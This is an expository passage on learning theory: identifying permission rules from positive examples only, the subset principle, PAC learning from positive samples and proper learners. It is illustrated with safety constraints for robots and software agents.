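A robot with such a list could take only actions that every rule on the list permits. Once the correct rule is always on the list, the robot does nothing forbidden. Before then, it has little protection against forbidden actions. When it has seen no actions at all, it avoids only a₁, so it might take a₇ even if a₇ wipes the disk.

Other researchers have changed the examples instead of the guesses. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues (2026) give the learner each string along with a trace of the computation by which a machine accepts it, and this makes classes identifiable across the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammars by power.

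### Which demonstrations would confirm a rule

Before relying on safe demonstrations, engineers can look for a finite set of demonstrations for each candidate rule that would rule out every stricter candidate. For a box, two runs at opposite corners are enough, and the engineers can ask the staff to perform those runs instead of waiting for them to come up in ordinary work.

The rules "no limits" and "all permitted" have no tell-tale set, so engineers should treat them as unconfirmable, however long the record of safe behaviour. Labels wouldn't confirm them either, since the first negative example could always come later, but they would eventually expose a wrong guess. With demonstrations alone, the robot may discover its mistake only by performing a forbidden action.

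A finite class always has tell-tale sets, but they can be too large to be useful. If an agent has 10,000 commands and at most one is forbidden, the only tell-tale set for "all permitted" is the full list. If nobody ever has a reason to use one of those commands, safe demonstrations of the other 9,999 do not show whether it is harmless or wipes the disk. By contrast, two runs can confirm that all 10,000 settings of a vehicle with 100 speeds and 100 loads are permitted.

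## Choosing the most restrictive rule that fits the examples

A machine often has to act before it has seen enough examples to confirm any rule, so it needs a way to choose among the rules that fit so far. In the 1980s the linguist Robert Berwick proposed a cautious method, now known as the subset principle. The learner never guesses a rule if a strictly smaller rule in the class also fits the examples. A museum robot that has watched people sweep and dust would guess "daily care" rather than "full care" or "anything goes".

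The principle applies to two rules only when one permits everything the other permits. Permitting fewer items is not by itself a reason to prefer a rule.

### The argument for the subset principle

The case for the principle rests on five premises:

1. The learner sees only positive examples, and every permitted item eventually appears.
2. If the guess leaves out a permitted item, that item eventually appears and refutes the guess.
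3. If the guess strictly contains the true rule, no example ever refutes it.
4. The learner abandons a guess only when an example refutes it.
5. If a guess strictly contains another rule that fits, the smaller rule may be the true one.

A learner whose guess strictly contains the true rule keeps that guess forever (premises 3 and 4). A learner that ignores the subset principle always runs this risk (premise 5). A learner that follows the principle may still guess wrongly, but later examples will expose the mistake.

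Premise 4 differs from the others because it describes how the learner behaves, and a designer could build a learner that behaves differently. Theorists call a learner that satisfies this premise conservative. Lange and colleagues point out that a conservative learner that identifies every rule in a class never overgeneralizes on any of them, because it could not recover if it did.

A conservative learner can succeed where a learner that uses a fixed list of rules fails. Zeugmann and Lange show this in *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages* with a class like that of the software agent that is permitted either exactly one command or all commands. In a numbered list, "all commands" would have to come after every one-command rule, which is impossible because there are infinitely many of them. A conservative learner, which needs no list, guesses that only the command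 it has seen is permitted, and switches to "all commands" when it sees a different one.

### The smallest box

The principle is easy to follow for the warehouse vehicle. The learner keeps the lowest and highest speeds and loads it has seen, and widens a limit only when a new run falls outside it.

| Safe run | Speed (m/s) | Load (kg) | Smallest box after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | speed 2, load 100 |
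| 2 | 1 | 300 | speed 1 to 2, load 100 to 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 200 | no change |
| 4 | 4 | 150 | speed 1 to 4, load 100 to 300 |

Counting only whole-number speeds and loads, the final box contains 4 × 201 = 804 settings, but the learner has seen only four of them. One of the unseen settings is 4 metres per second with 300 kilograms, twice the load anyone has carried at that speed.

Any box that contains the four runs must include the whole range from 1 to 4 metres per second and from 100 to 300 kilograms. The smallest box has exactly these limits, so it lies inside every other box that fits. It is therefore both the strictest fitting rule and the closure. Machine-learning researchers call it the most specific generalization of the examples. In Tom Mitchell's version-space method, the strictest fitting rules form the specific boundary, which for boxes is always a single box.

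### Several strictest rules, or none

In other classes, the strictest rule and the closure can differ. Suppose the museum robot first sees someone polish. "Full care", "anything goes" and "restoration" all fit, and the closure contains only polishing. The principle rules out "anything goes", which contains the other two, but leaves both "full care" and "restoration", since neither contains the other. If the robot picks "full care" and the correct rule is "restoration", it will sweep, mop and dust against the rules until it sees someone use bleach.

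So a learner can follow the subset principle and still permit forbidden things. The principle protects it only from mistakes that no positive example can correct, and a mistake that a later example will correct may do a lot of harm before then. The one-forbidden-action class is worse. After the learner has seen a₇, every rule "all except aₙ" with n other than 7 is a strictest fitting rule, and each permits infinitely many actions that nobody has tried.

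There may also be no strictest rule that fits the examples. For example, a pump may be allowed to be off or to run at any speed from some minimum upward, where the minimum is an unknown whole number and there is no top speed. If the learner has only seen the pump off, every minimum fits and a higher one is always stricter, so any guess breaks the principle. But the learner can wait until it sees the pump run. If the pump runs at 40, the strictest rule is a minimum of 40, and if it later runs at 25, the learner lowers the minimum to 25. The true minimum eventually appears in any text, so the class is identifiable. The closure exists throughout, even at the start, when it permits only keeping the pump off.

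### When a learner has to overgeneralize

The subset principle is not sufficient for identifying a language from positive examples, although Lust, in *Universal Grammar as a Model of the Initial State*, reports an argument, based on Angluin's work, that it is "necessary and sufficient". A learner that always guesses the smallest box that fits the examples follows the principle even when the class also includes "no limits", but no learner can identify that class.

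Whether the principle is necessary depends on whether the learner has to be a computer program. If it doesn't have to be one, every identifiable class has a conservative learner. The learner in the proof of Angluin's theorem guesses a rule only after seeing the rule's whole tell-tale set, so it becomes conservative if it also keeps each guess until an example contradicts it.

Zeugmann and Lange describe a class of rules that a computer program can learn only if it sometimes overgeneralizes. In essence, each computer program k has its own row of numbered commands, and a broad rule permits the whole row. If program k stops after t steps, the class also contains t narrow rules, which permit only the first command, the first two, and so on up to the first t. If program k never stops, its row has only the broad rule.

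A learner can identify this class by running program k for one more step after each example. It guesses the broad rule until the program stops. If the program stops after t steps, the learner switches to the narrow rule that ends at the highest command seen so far, unless that command lies beyond the first t, in which case the broad rule is correct. The learner succeeds because it violates premise 4. If the program stops after a million steps and the true rule permits three commands, the learner permits the entire row for a million examples and then switches to a narrow rule, although no example has contradicted the broad one.

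Now suppose some program could identify the class without ever overgeneralizing. Anyone could use it to find out whether program k ever stops:

1. Show the learner the commands in row k in order, until its guess permits all the commands shown and the next one too. This must happen eventually, or the learner would fail on the broad rule.
2. Say it happens after m commands. If program k stopped after m steps or more, the class would contain the rule that permits exactly the first m commands, and the learner's guess would be too broad for that rule.
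3. Since the learner never overgeneralizes, program k either stops in fewer than m steps or never stops. Run it for m steps to see which.

No program can work out for every other program whether it stops, so no such learner exists.

*Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning* (Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur, 1992) shows exactly which classes a conservative program can identify. They are the classes whose rules can be listed so that a single program produces a complete tell-tale set for each rule and then stops. Angluin's condition for ordinary identification is weaker because her program never has to indicate that a set is complete. According to Zeugmann and colleagues, Shyam Kapur and Gianfranco Bilardi found an equivalent condition that is closer to the subset principle. It requires a program that lists pairs, each containing a finite set of examples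 and a strictest rule that fits them, so that every rule in the class appears in at least one pair.

The class built from stopping programs is contrived, and many useful classes don't have this problem. Lange and colleagues report that a conservative program can identify a class if each item belongs to only finitely many rules and a program can list them all. The multiples of whole numbers qualify, because a program can list the divisors of any number. Pattern languages also qualify. Zeugmann and Lange describe one method in which the learner makes no guess until it has seen all the shortest strings of some pattern that fits. A machine with such a learner would need instructions for what to do while it has no guess.

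### Learners that forget earlier examples

So far the learner has been able to consult every example it has seen, but a child presumably doesn't store every sentence. Janet Dean Fodor and William Sakas, in *The Subset Principle in Syntax* (2005), studied what happens when a learner remembers only its current grammar and hears one new sentence at a time. If that sentence forces a change, it is the only evidence available, so the learner adopts the strictest grammar that fits it. The learner then gives up parts of the language it had already acquired correctly, which Fodor and Sakas call retrenchment.

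The museum robot can have the same problem. Suppose the true rule is "anything goes". The robot sees someone use bleach and guesses "restoration", the strictest rule that allows it. Then it sees someone dust, which "restoration" forbids, so it switches to "daily care", the strictest rule that allows dusting, and forgets about the bleach. The next time someone uses bleach, it returns to "restoration". It may alternate between the two rules forever, whereas a robot that remembered both actions would have found the right rule after the second.

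The robot could instead keep everything its old guess permitted, but that may preserve a mistake. Suppose it sees polishing, guesses "full care", and then sees bleach. The only rule that permits bleaching and everything in "full care" is "anything goes". If the true rule is "restoration", the robot has overgeneralized, and no positive example will correct it.

A learner of boxes avoids this dilemma. Its current box lies inside the true one, so it can safely keep the whole box. It needs only the box's four limits from earlier runs, because widening the old box to include the new run gives the same result as starting again from all the data. This works whenever the closure of the examples is itself a rule in the class. Zeugmann and Lange report that pattern languages can also be learned from just the last guess and the next string, because the learner can reconstruct the evidence for its guess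 from the guess itself.

### Safety and excessive caution

The safest policy for a machine is to permit only the closure of the demonstrations. If the hypothesis class contains the true rule and every demonstration was safe, the closure contains nothing forbidden. This guarantee holds from the first demonstration, even if the class isn't identifiable.

However, the machine also rejects harmless actions that nobody showed it. Suppose the vehicle's true limits are 1 to 5 metres per second and 0 to 300 kilograms. In whole numbers, that makes 5 × 301 = 1,505 permitted settings. The smallest box around the four runs leaves out 701 of them, including every setting with no load.

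An agent loses far more usefulness if it has 10,000 commands and at most one is forbidden. After watching 1,000 different commands, the agent refuses the other 9,000, of which at least 8,999 are harmless. If it instead guesses one of the strictest rules that fit, it refuses one untried command and permits the other 8,999. But if one of the 9,000 does wipe the disk, and nothing indicates which, the agent has only a 1 in 9,000 chance of having refused the right one. Whether refusing all 9,000 is worth the lost usefulness depends on how bad it would be to lose the disk and how easily someone could demonstrate more commands.

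Engineers who build such systems often loosen the strict rule. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* describes a method that fits one or more boxes around expert behaviour and forbids everything outside them. The system then trains an agent under these constraints and drops any that the agent rarely violates, on the theory that a real constraint keeps the agent from a reward. In a small navigation example, this leaves one of six constraints. The remaining rule is easier to read, but it permits regions where no expert went, and the demonstrations don't show that those regions are safe.

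The same work includes an experiment in which a simulated robot has to avoid hazards while either travelling to a goal or pushing a box. When the researchers trained the robot to reach a goal under constraints learned from goal demonstrations, it earned an average reward of 13.9 and a cost of 27.9, where cost measures violations of the true constraints. Under constraints learned from box-pushing, the cost fell to 4.5, largely because the robot achieved almost nothing, earning a reward of only 0.5. When the task was box-pushing, constraints learned from goal demonstrations were too loose and roughly doubled the cost, from 26.2 to 54.5, with no gain in reward.

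### One unsafe run among the safe ones

Suppose a driver takes the vehicle out at 6 metres per second with 500 kilograms, nothing goes wrong, and someone records the run as safe. The smallest box grows to 1 to 6 metres per second and 100 to 500 kilograms, or 6 × 401 = 2,406 settings. Only 1,005 of these are within the true limits. A single bad record has made the learner permit 1,401 forbidden settings, and no number of good runs will shrink the box.

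The harm from a mistaken example depends on how broadly the class generalizes. In the one-forbidden-action class, a recording of the forbidden action adds only that action to the closure. In the museum, a robot that has seen sweeping and one mistaken use of bleach is left with "anything goes", the only rule that permits both. If the class had not included that rule, no rule would have fitted, which would have shown that something was wrong with the records.

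A learner can protect itself against one bad record by permitting an item only if it stays in the closure no matter which single demonstration is left out. One of those closures leaves out the bad record and so contains nothing forbidden, which means that no forbidden item can be in all of them. For the vehicle, the learner uses the second-lowest and second-highest values instead of the extremes. The five runs then give a box of 2 to 4 metres per second and 150 to 300 kilograms. All 453 settings in the box are within the true limits, compared with the 804 that the learner could permit when it trusted every record. In the one-forbidden-action class, the agent has to see each command in two separate demonstrations before using it. This method does not protect the learner if the reckless driver makes the same run twice.

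## How many positive examples approximate learning needs

The smallest box around a set of safe runs contains no forbidden runs, but it may exclude many harmless ones. How many it excludes depends on how many safe runs the learner has seen. Valiant's theory of approximate learning lets us calculate how many the learner needs.

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, items arrive at random from a distribution D that the learner doesn't know. In the standard version, the learner sees n independent items with their correct labels and then outputs a rule. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels the next item from D. A class is learnable if, for every error ε and failure chance δ above zero, some number n of examples is enough to bring the error down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The same n has to work for every rule in the class and every distribution.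 Unlike Gold's learner, a PAC learner therefore has to succeed within a number of examples fixed in advance, but it can get rare items wrong.

The number of labelled examples needed depends on how rich the class is. A class shatters a set of items if its rules can label those items in every possible way. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Boxes on the chart of speed against load have VC dimension 4. They shatter four settings arranged in a diamond, because for every subset of the four, some box contains exactly those settings. They can't shatter five, because a box that contains the fastest, slowest, heaviest and lightest of the five contains all five. The one-forbidden-action class has VC dimension 1, since none of its rules forbids two actions.

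A class is PAC learnable from labelled examples exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Any learner that outputs a rule from the class fitting all the examples will succeed after a number of examples proportional to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Steve Hanneke, in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), showed that a different learner needs only about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

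### Samples from the permitted region

In the positive-only version, the learner sees only permitted items from D, but its error is measured over all of D. Suppose half the requests to the warehouse vehicle are for unsafe settings. The staff turn these down and record only the safe runs. The learner must classify every request, but the recordings don't show whether unsafe requests are common or what they look like.

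For boxes, about 351 runs are enough when ε and δ are both 0.05. Suppose a strip runs along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides, just wide enough to catch 1.25% of safe runs. If at least one recorded run lands in each strip, the smallest box around the recorded runs reaches into all four, so it misses at most 4 × 1.25% = 5% of safe runs. The chance that n runs all miss a particular strip is 0.9875ⁿ, so the chance that any strip stays empty is at most four times that. In general, (4/ε) ln(4/δ) runs are enough to keep this chance at or below δ, which here gives 80 × ln 80.

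Limits on ten quantities instead of two give twenty strips and raise the bound to 2,397 runs. Labels wouldn't lower these numbers, because the smallest-box learner ignores negative examples.

The learner errs only by refusing what the rule allows. If the vehicle moves to a warehouse with heavier loads, the 5% figure no longer holds and the vehicle may refuse far more often. It still won't permit anything the rule forbids, provided the true rule is a box.

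Adding the rule "no limits" makes the class of boxes unidentifiable from a text, but approximate learning needs no more examples than before. If there really are no limits, 351 runs still give a box that covers 95% of future runs, with the same 95% confidence, even though the learner never finds out that there are no limits.

### The criterion for learning from positive examples

The same strategy works for many other classes if the learner is improper, meaning that it can output any set, including one that is not a rule in the class. The learner outputs the closure of its examples, which permits nothing forbidden, so its error depends only on how much the closure leaves out.

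An improper learner, which may output a rule from outside the class, can learn a class from positive examples exactly when the set of all finite intersections of its rules has finite VC dimension. Balas Natarajan began this work in 1987 with learners that must never permit a forbidden item and must output a rule from the class. Haim Shvaytser and Jyrki Kivinen dropped the second requirement and bounded the number of examples. In a 1989 doctoral thesis, Mihály Gereb-Graus found the criterion for learners that may err in both directions, and this criterion later became a textbook exercise.

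An equivalent test that is easier to apply is to look for k items such that one rule permits all of them and, for each item, another rule permits all of them except that one. Hanneke (2024) studied the largest such k, the "1-centered star number", in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*. This number equals the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains every rule and every intersection of rules. Positive examples are enough exactly when it is finite, so every class that cannot be learned from positive examples contains copies of the one-forbidden-action problem of every finite size.

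To see why a finite k is enough, suppose the learner has n + 1 positive examples and sets one aside at random. The closure of the others misses that example only if some rule permits all the others and forbids it. At most k of the n + 1 examples can be missed this way, because together they form the pattern described above. The closure of n examples therefore misses, on average, at most k/(n + 1) of the permitted items that arrive. For boxes, k is 4, so after 351 runs the average is at most 4/352, or about 1.1%.

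The sample bound is similar to the one for labelled data. According to *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026), about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε positive examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the VC dimension of the intersections. This doesn't change d for boxes, because the intersection of two boxes is a box, but for other classes d may go from a small number to infinity.

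### One forbidden action

The one-forbidden-action class is the extreme case. Its VC dimension is 1, but the VC dimension of its intersections is unbounded. Intersecting "all except a₂" with "all except a₅" forbids both actions, and further intersections can forbid any finite set, so the intersections shatter every finite set of actions.

With labelled requests, 59 examples are enough to keep the error to at most 5%, with at most a 5% chance of failure. As with an informant, the learner permits everything until it sees an action labelled "forbidden". If the forbidden action makes up more than 5% of requests, the chance that it is absent from all 59 examples is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If it makes up 5% or less, permitting it causes at most 5% error.

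Without labels, no number of positive examples is enough. Suppose the staff show the learner 1,000 actions chosen evenly from a million permitted ones. One other action, picked at random, is forbidden and accounts for half of all requests. The examples give no information about which of the roughly 999,000 unseen actions is forbidden. If the learner permits at least half of the unseen actions, it has at least an even chance of permitting the forbidden one, which would make it wrong about half of all requests. If it permits fewer, it refuses about half of the permitted actions or more, which is about a quarter of all requests or more. More examples don't solve the problem, because the staff could be choosing from a longer list.

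Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner cannot learn this class if it must never permit a forbidden action, even when it can also query whether particular actions are permitted.

Leaving out "all permitted" makes the class identifiable from a text but doesn't help with approximate learning, because "all except aₙ" permits any finite set of actions that doesn't include aₙ. Gold's learner can see as many examples as it needs, but a PAC learner must succeed with the same number of examples whichever action is forbidden.

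| Class | Identifiable from a text | PAC learnable from positive examples | VC dimension | VC dimension of intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finite boxes, two quantities | yes | yes | 4 | 4 |
| the same, plus "no limits" | no | yes | 4 | 4 |
| exactly one forbidden action | yes | no | 1 | unbounded |
| at most one forbidden action | no | no | 1 | unbounded |

### Why half-planes fail

Suppose the vehicle tips over when it is both fast and heavy, so the safe settings are those on one side of a straight line on the chart. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so they are easy to learn from labelled data.

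For any number of safe settings along an arc that bulges away from the origin, a straight line can cut off any one of them and leave all the others on the safe side. The arc therefore contains a one-forbidden-action problem of any size. The closure of the demonstrated runs is the polygon whose corners are the outermost runs. If all the runs lie on the arc, this polygon contains no other point of the arc, however many runs there are.

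Engineers would have to know how much extra load is as bad as a given increase in speed, which fixes the slope of the line. Knowing only that more speed and more load are both worse isn't enough, because all the lines that cut single settings off this arc are consistent with that. Once the slope is known, only the line's position is unknown, and 59 safe runs would again be enough for an error and a failure chance of 0.05 each.

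These failures depend on distributions that put the runs in awkward places. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) shows that every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the distribution is smooth enough relative to one the learner can sample. It also shows that merely knowing that permitted items make up at least some fixed share of the total doesn't help.

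### Learners that must choose a rule from the class

A proper learner must output a rule from the hypothesis class. Engineers might require this because a half-plane is easier to check than a polygon with forty corners, or because the curator will only approve one of the five museum rules. The requirement changes which classes are learnable from positive examples alone, but not which are learnable from labelled data.

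The museum class shows the difference. Suppose the staff only ever polish, and consider two possibilities:

- The true rule is "restoration", and half the requests to the robot are to polish and half to sweep.
- The true rule is "full care", and half the requests are to polish and half to bleach.

The robot sees only polishing in both cases. An improper learner outputs {polish} and makes no mistakes. A proper learner has to pick one of the five rules, and each rule is wrong about at least half the requests in one of the two cases. Even if the robot picks at random, its chance of being right can't be above one half in both cases. The class is identifiable from a text only because a text for "restoration" must eventually include bleaching.

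If the closure of every finite set of examples is itself a rule in the class, as it is for boxes, a proper learner can output the closure of the examples it has seen. In 1987 Natarajan proved that a class must have this property for a proper learner to learn it without ever permitting a forbidden item. He conjectured that the property is still necessary if the learner is allowed a few such errors.

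*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, by Ben-David and colleagues, refutes the conjecture with a small class. For a software agent, each rule in the class would permit only "read", only "write", or both plus exactly one other command. If the examples contain both reads and writes but no other commands, their closure is {read, write}, which is not a rule in the class. A proper learner therefore has to permit some third command, and the examples don't indicate which.

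The learner can draw the third command at random from a list of 1,600. Each forbidden command then has at most a 1 in 1,600 chance of being the one it permits, so on average the learner wrongly permits at most 1 in 1,600 requests. The chance that it wrongly permits more than 2.5% of requests is therefore at most 2.5%. The true third command must be rare, since it hasn't appeared in a large sample, so leaving it out causes few errors.

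This satisfies the definition of learning but is poorly suited to keeping a machine safe, because PAC error measures how often mistakes occur, not how much damage they do. The improper learner would permit only reading and writing, while the proper learner always permits a command nobody has tried, which might wipe the disk.

### Spreading the risk over several rules

Ben-David and colleagues turn this trick into a general condition, uniform exterior separability. For every fraction η, the same list length M must work for every finite set of positive examples the learner might see. M works for a set if the class contains M rules (repeats allowed) that all fit the examples and, for each item outside the closure, at most a fraction η of those rules permit it.

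They prove that a proper learner that can make random choices can learn a class from positive examples exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and satisfies this condition. The learner picks a rule at random from the list. Every forbidden item lies outside the closure, so the learner is unlikely to permit it. Finite VC dimension ensures that any rule that fits enough examples refuses few permitted items. The learner needs as many examples as learning from labelled data does, up to logarithmic factors.

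For the converse, let S be any finite set of positive examples and x any item outside its closure, so that some rule permits S and forbids x. Suppose that rule is true, half of all requests are for x, and the rest are spread evenly over S. The learner sees only items from S, so its behaviour does not depend on x. To succeed in every case, it must rarely permit any particular x. Its random outputs therefore have the required property, and because the VC dimension is finite, a list of bounded length can replace them.

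The museum class fails the test. After the example of polishing, every rule that fits permits either sweeping or bleaching, so at least half the rules in any list permit the same one of the two. A pump with no top speed and an unknown minimum speed also fails. If the learner has only seen the pump off, all the rules in any finite list permit every speed above the highest minimum in that list. A proper learner can still handle each particular pump by guessing a higher minimum as examples of "off" accumulate, but the number of examples it needs depends on the true minimum.

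### Chance and the limits of fitting the data

Sometimes the random choice is necessary. Suppose the agent may use "read" and exactly one other command, and every example is a read. Given this sample, a deterministic learner always picks the same second command, say a₇. If a₇ is forbidden and makes up half of all requests, the learner is wrong half the time, and more reads won't change its answer. A learner that tosses a coin eleven times can instead choose among 2,048 commands. Ben-David and colleagues show that the number of tosses generally grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

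A deterministic learner can sometimes get its randomness from the examples. In the class where a rule permits "read", "write", or both plus a third command, the learner can choose the third command by counting the reads. If 3,127 of 10,000 examples are reads, it permits command number 3,127. When both "read" and "write" are common, no particular count is likely, so the count works as a random draw.

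When reads are very rare, though, the count becomes predictable, so the learner has to ignore the reads. If at most 100 of the 10,000 examples are reads and no third command has appeared, it outputs "write only", a rule that its own examples contradict.

A deterministic learner that fits every example fails on this class. Given one read and n − 1 writes, it must always add the same third command. If reads make up one in n of the permitted requests, this sample comes up more than a quarter of the time. The third command may be forbidden and account for half of all requests. With labelled data, by contrast, any learner that fits the examples succeeds on a class of finite VC dimension.

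### A class that the standard axioms cannot settle

In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David and colleagues proved that the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC), if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic proper learner can learn a particular class of VC dimension 2 from positive examples alone.

The "marker class" has an infinite set A of ordinary items and an infinite list of special items called markers, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. A rule permits either only a single item, or all of A and exactly one marker. Once the learner has seen two different items from A, the closure is A, which is not a rule in the class. The learner has to add a marker without knowing which one is permitted, or fall back on a single item and refuse almost everything. A randomized learner succeeds by picking a marker at random. A deterministic learner must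 use the sample to choose a marker, in a way that doesn't choose any marker too often.

Whether the learner can do this depends on the size of A. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can assign a different real number to each item, find a fraction with plenty of examples on either side, and use the number of examples below it as a lottery draw. If A is vastly larger, this can't work. By the Erdős–Rado theorem, which extends Ramsey's theorem to infinitely many colours, A has an infinite subset for each sample size on which the learner gives the same kind of answer to every sample without repeats. It either always adds the same marker or always retreats to a single item, so it fails on a suitable distribution over that subset. The AI model GPT-6-Pro suggested using the Erdős–Rado theorem.

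Ben-David and colleagues then choose a size for A that falls between the two cases. Infinite sets come in increasing sizes, starting with ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, followed by ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The first size beyond all of these is ℵ_ω. In some models of ZFC there are more than ℵ_ω real numbers, so a deterministic learner exists when A has this size. In others, ℵ_ω is large enough for the Erdős–Rado argument, and no such learner exists. So no measure like VC dimension, for which finitely many items and rules are enough to prove a lower bound, can characterize deterministic proper learning.

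This does not happen on a countable domain, such as the set of all possible commands, texts or digital settings. There, ZFC proves that a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, has uniform exterior separability, and contains the closure of each single item.

The proof relies on numbering the items. Every item in a sample comes from the finite part of the list that ends at the sample's highest-numbered item, so only finitely many samples of a given size share that highest item. For each such group of samples, the learner's answers can be fixed in advance so that only a few samples lead it to permit any particular forbidden item.

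A deterministic learner may need a great many examples. The bound for countable domains is proportional to 2³ᵈ/(εδ)³, and with ε and δ both at 0.05, 1/(εδ)³ alone is 64 million. Nobody knows whether so many are necessary. A learner that can make random choices does not need as many, and one that uses the order of its examples may not either. The theorem requires the learner to ignore that order because a random order is itself a source of randomness.

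## Assumptions about how the examples are drawn

A PAC learner has to succeed on every distribution, including those under which some permitted action almost never appears. If the engineers know that permitted actions turn up regularly, the learner can treat a long absence as evidence that an action is forbidden, which partly substitutes for a negative example.

Suppose every permitted action has a probability of at least 0.01 of appearing in any one demonstration, and the demonstrations are independent. If the curator allowed bleaching, the chance of n demonstrations without it would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 459. So a robot that bans whatever it hasn't seen in 459 demonstrations has less than a 1% chance of wrongly banning any particular permitted action. The chance that bleaching is permitted, given that it never appeared, also depends on how plausible that was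 beforehand. If there are 100 permitted actions, 917 demonstrations are enough to keep the chance of wrongly banning any of them below 1%. If the minimum probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the robot needs 4,603 demonstrations to keep the chance below 1% for a single action.

### Rules that come with probabilities

The strongest assumption is that each rule determines exactly how often every item appears. In *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) studied grammars that attach a probability to each choice made in building a sentence. The learner has a list of these grammars, with a prior probability for each, and sees sentences drawn independently from the true grammar. It guesses the grammar with the highest prior multiplied by the probability of the sample under that grammar.

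One of Horning's examples uses ten strings of a's and b's, such as "baa" and "abba", with 32 letters in all and an even number of a's in each string. A permissive grammar that generates all strings of a's and b's has four equally likely options at each letter, so it gives the sample a probability of 1/4³². A stricter grammar that generates only strings with an even number of a's has three options at each letter and gives the sample a probability of 1/3³², about 10,000 times as high. The permissive grammar is simpler and has a prior 256 times as high, but the stricter one still ends up about 39 times as probable. Although the permissive grammar can generate every string in the sample, it also gives probability to strings with an odd number of a's, and the sample contains none.

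The list of grammars may be infinite, but the learner doesn't have to score all of them. Once it has a score for one grammar that fits, it can ignore every grammar whose prior is lower than that score, because no sample has a probability above 1.

Horning's learner must identify the correct grammar, as in Gold's theory, but only with high probability. Horning proved that, for almost any choice of priors, the chance of a wrong guess falls below any chosen level once the sample is large enough. This holds even for classes of grammars that no learner can identify from every text.

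*Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2013) proves a related result that doesn't rely on priors. If a program can list the candidate distributions, and each is computable, an algorithm can identify the true one in the limit with probability one. The proof uses the strong law of large numbers, under which each item's observed frequency converges to its true probability.

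The learner can succeed knowing much less than the full distribution. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) assumes only that the learner can compute, for each rule and each item, a lower bound on how often the item appears if that rule is true. If the examples are independent, the learner can identify any class of computable rules that a program can list, again with probability one.

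The one-forbidden-action class shows how a lower bound helps. If each demonstration shows one action, infinitely many actions can't all have a probability of at least 0.01, but the bound can shrink along the list. Suppose each permitted action aₙ appears with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. The learner calls aₙ overdue once it has been absent for so long that a permitted aₙ would have at most a 1/2ⁿ chance of being absent that long. For a₇, this takes 619 demonstrations. The learner guesses "all except" the lowest-numbered overdue action, or "all permitted" if no action is overdue.

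The chances of a false alarm are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Because this sum is finite, only finitely many false alarms occur, with probability one, and each ends when the missing action turns up. A forbidden action, once overdue, stays overdue. The learner therefore settles on the right rule, although the class is not identifiable from a text. This may take a long time, since the action a₂₀ becomes overdue only after about 14.5 million demonstrations, and the learner may keep permitting it until then.

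Kapur and Bilardi's method also works if the learner knows the order of the frequencies instead of a lower bound on them. If a₇, when permitted, is at least as common as a₈, then a learner who sees hundreds of demonstrations of a₈ and none of a₇ can infer that a₇ is probably forbidden.

### Why random sampling alone is not enough

It doesn't help to know only that the demonstrations are independent draws from some distribution that gives every permitted action a positive probability. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), Dana Angluin proved in 1988 that a class that is not identifiable from a text is not identifiable from random examples either. For every learner, there is a rule in the class and a distribution over its items for which the learner has at least a one in three chance of never settling on the right answer. This is true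 even if the distribution is computable.

For the one-forbidden-action class, the argument resembles Gold's, except that the adversary chooses the frequencies of the actions instead of their order.

1. The adversary starts with a source that produces every action except a₁. If the learner is any good, there is some number n₁ of demonstrations after which it will probably guess "all except a₁".
2. The adversary picks an action so rare that it would hardly ever appear in n₁ demonstrations, and gives its probability to a₁. The source now omits the rare action instead. The first n₁ demonstrations will almost certainly look the same as before, so the learner will probably still guess "all except a₁", which is now wrong.
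3. After some larger number n₂, the learner will probably name the newly omitted action. The adversary swaps that action with one that is rarer still, and continues in this way.

The source produces every action in the limit, so the true rule is "all permitted". But after n₁, n₂, n₃, … demonstrations, the learner probably guesses that some action is forbidden, so it is unlikely to converge to the true rule. A known lower bound on the frequencies would block the second step, because the adversary could no longer make a₁ arbitrarily rare.

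This doesn't contradict Vitányi and Chater's theorem, because their learner works from a list of possible distributions. Each source the adversary uses may be computable, but no program can list all and only the computable distributions.

Random sampling makes learning faster where it was already possible. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if a class is identifiable from a text, the chance of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially as the number of random examples grows. If the class isn't identifiable, no learner can bring this chance to zero for every rule and distribution.

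### Predicting the next word

A learner that only has to predict what comes next can use a weaker assumption about the source. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, assume that some computer program, fed with random coin tosses, produces all the language the learner hears. The sentences need not be independent. The learner combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of length l bits an initial weight of 2⁻ˡ. A program that allows too many kinds of sentence loses weight as the words come in, because it assigned probability to words that never arrive.

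If the shortest program for the true source is K bits long, the learner gives that source a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The learner's predictions can then be worse than the true source's by at most K bits in total, even over an infinite amount of speech. Any probability the learner gives to an ungrammatical word leaves less for the words that can actually come next, which adds to this total. Chater and Vitányi conclude that the probabilities it gives to ungrammatical words add up, on average, to no more than K/ln 2. If K is a million, then over 100 million words the learner gives ungrammatical words an average probability of at most 1.44%.

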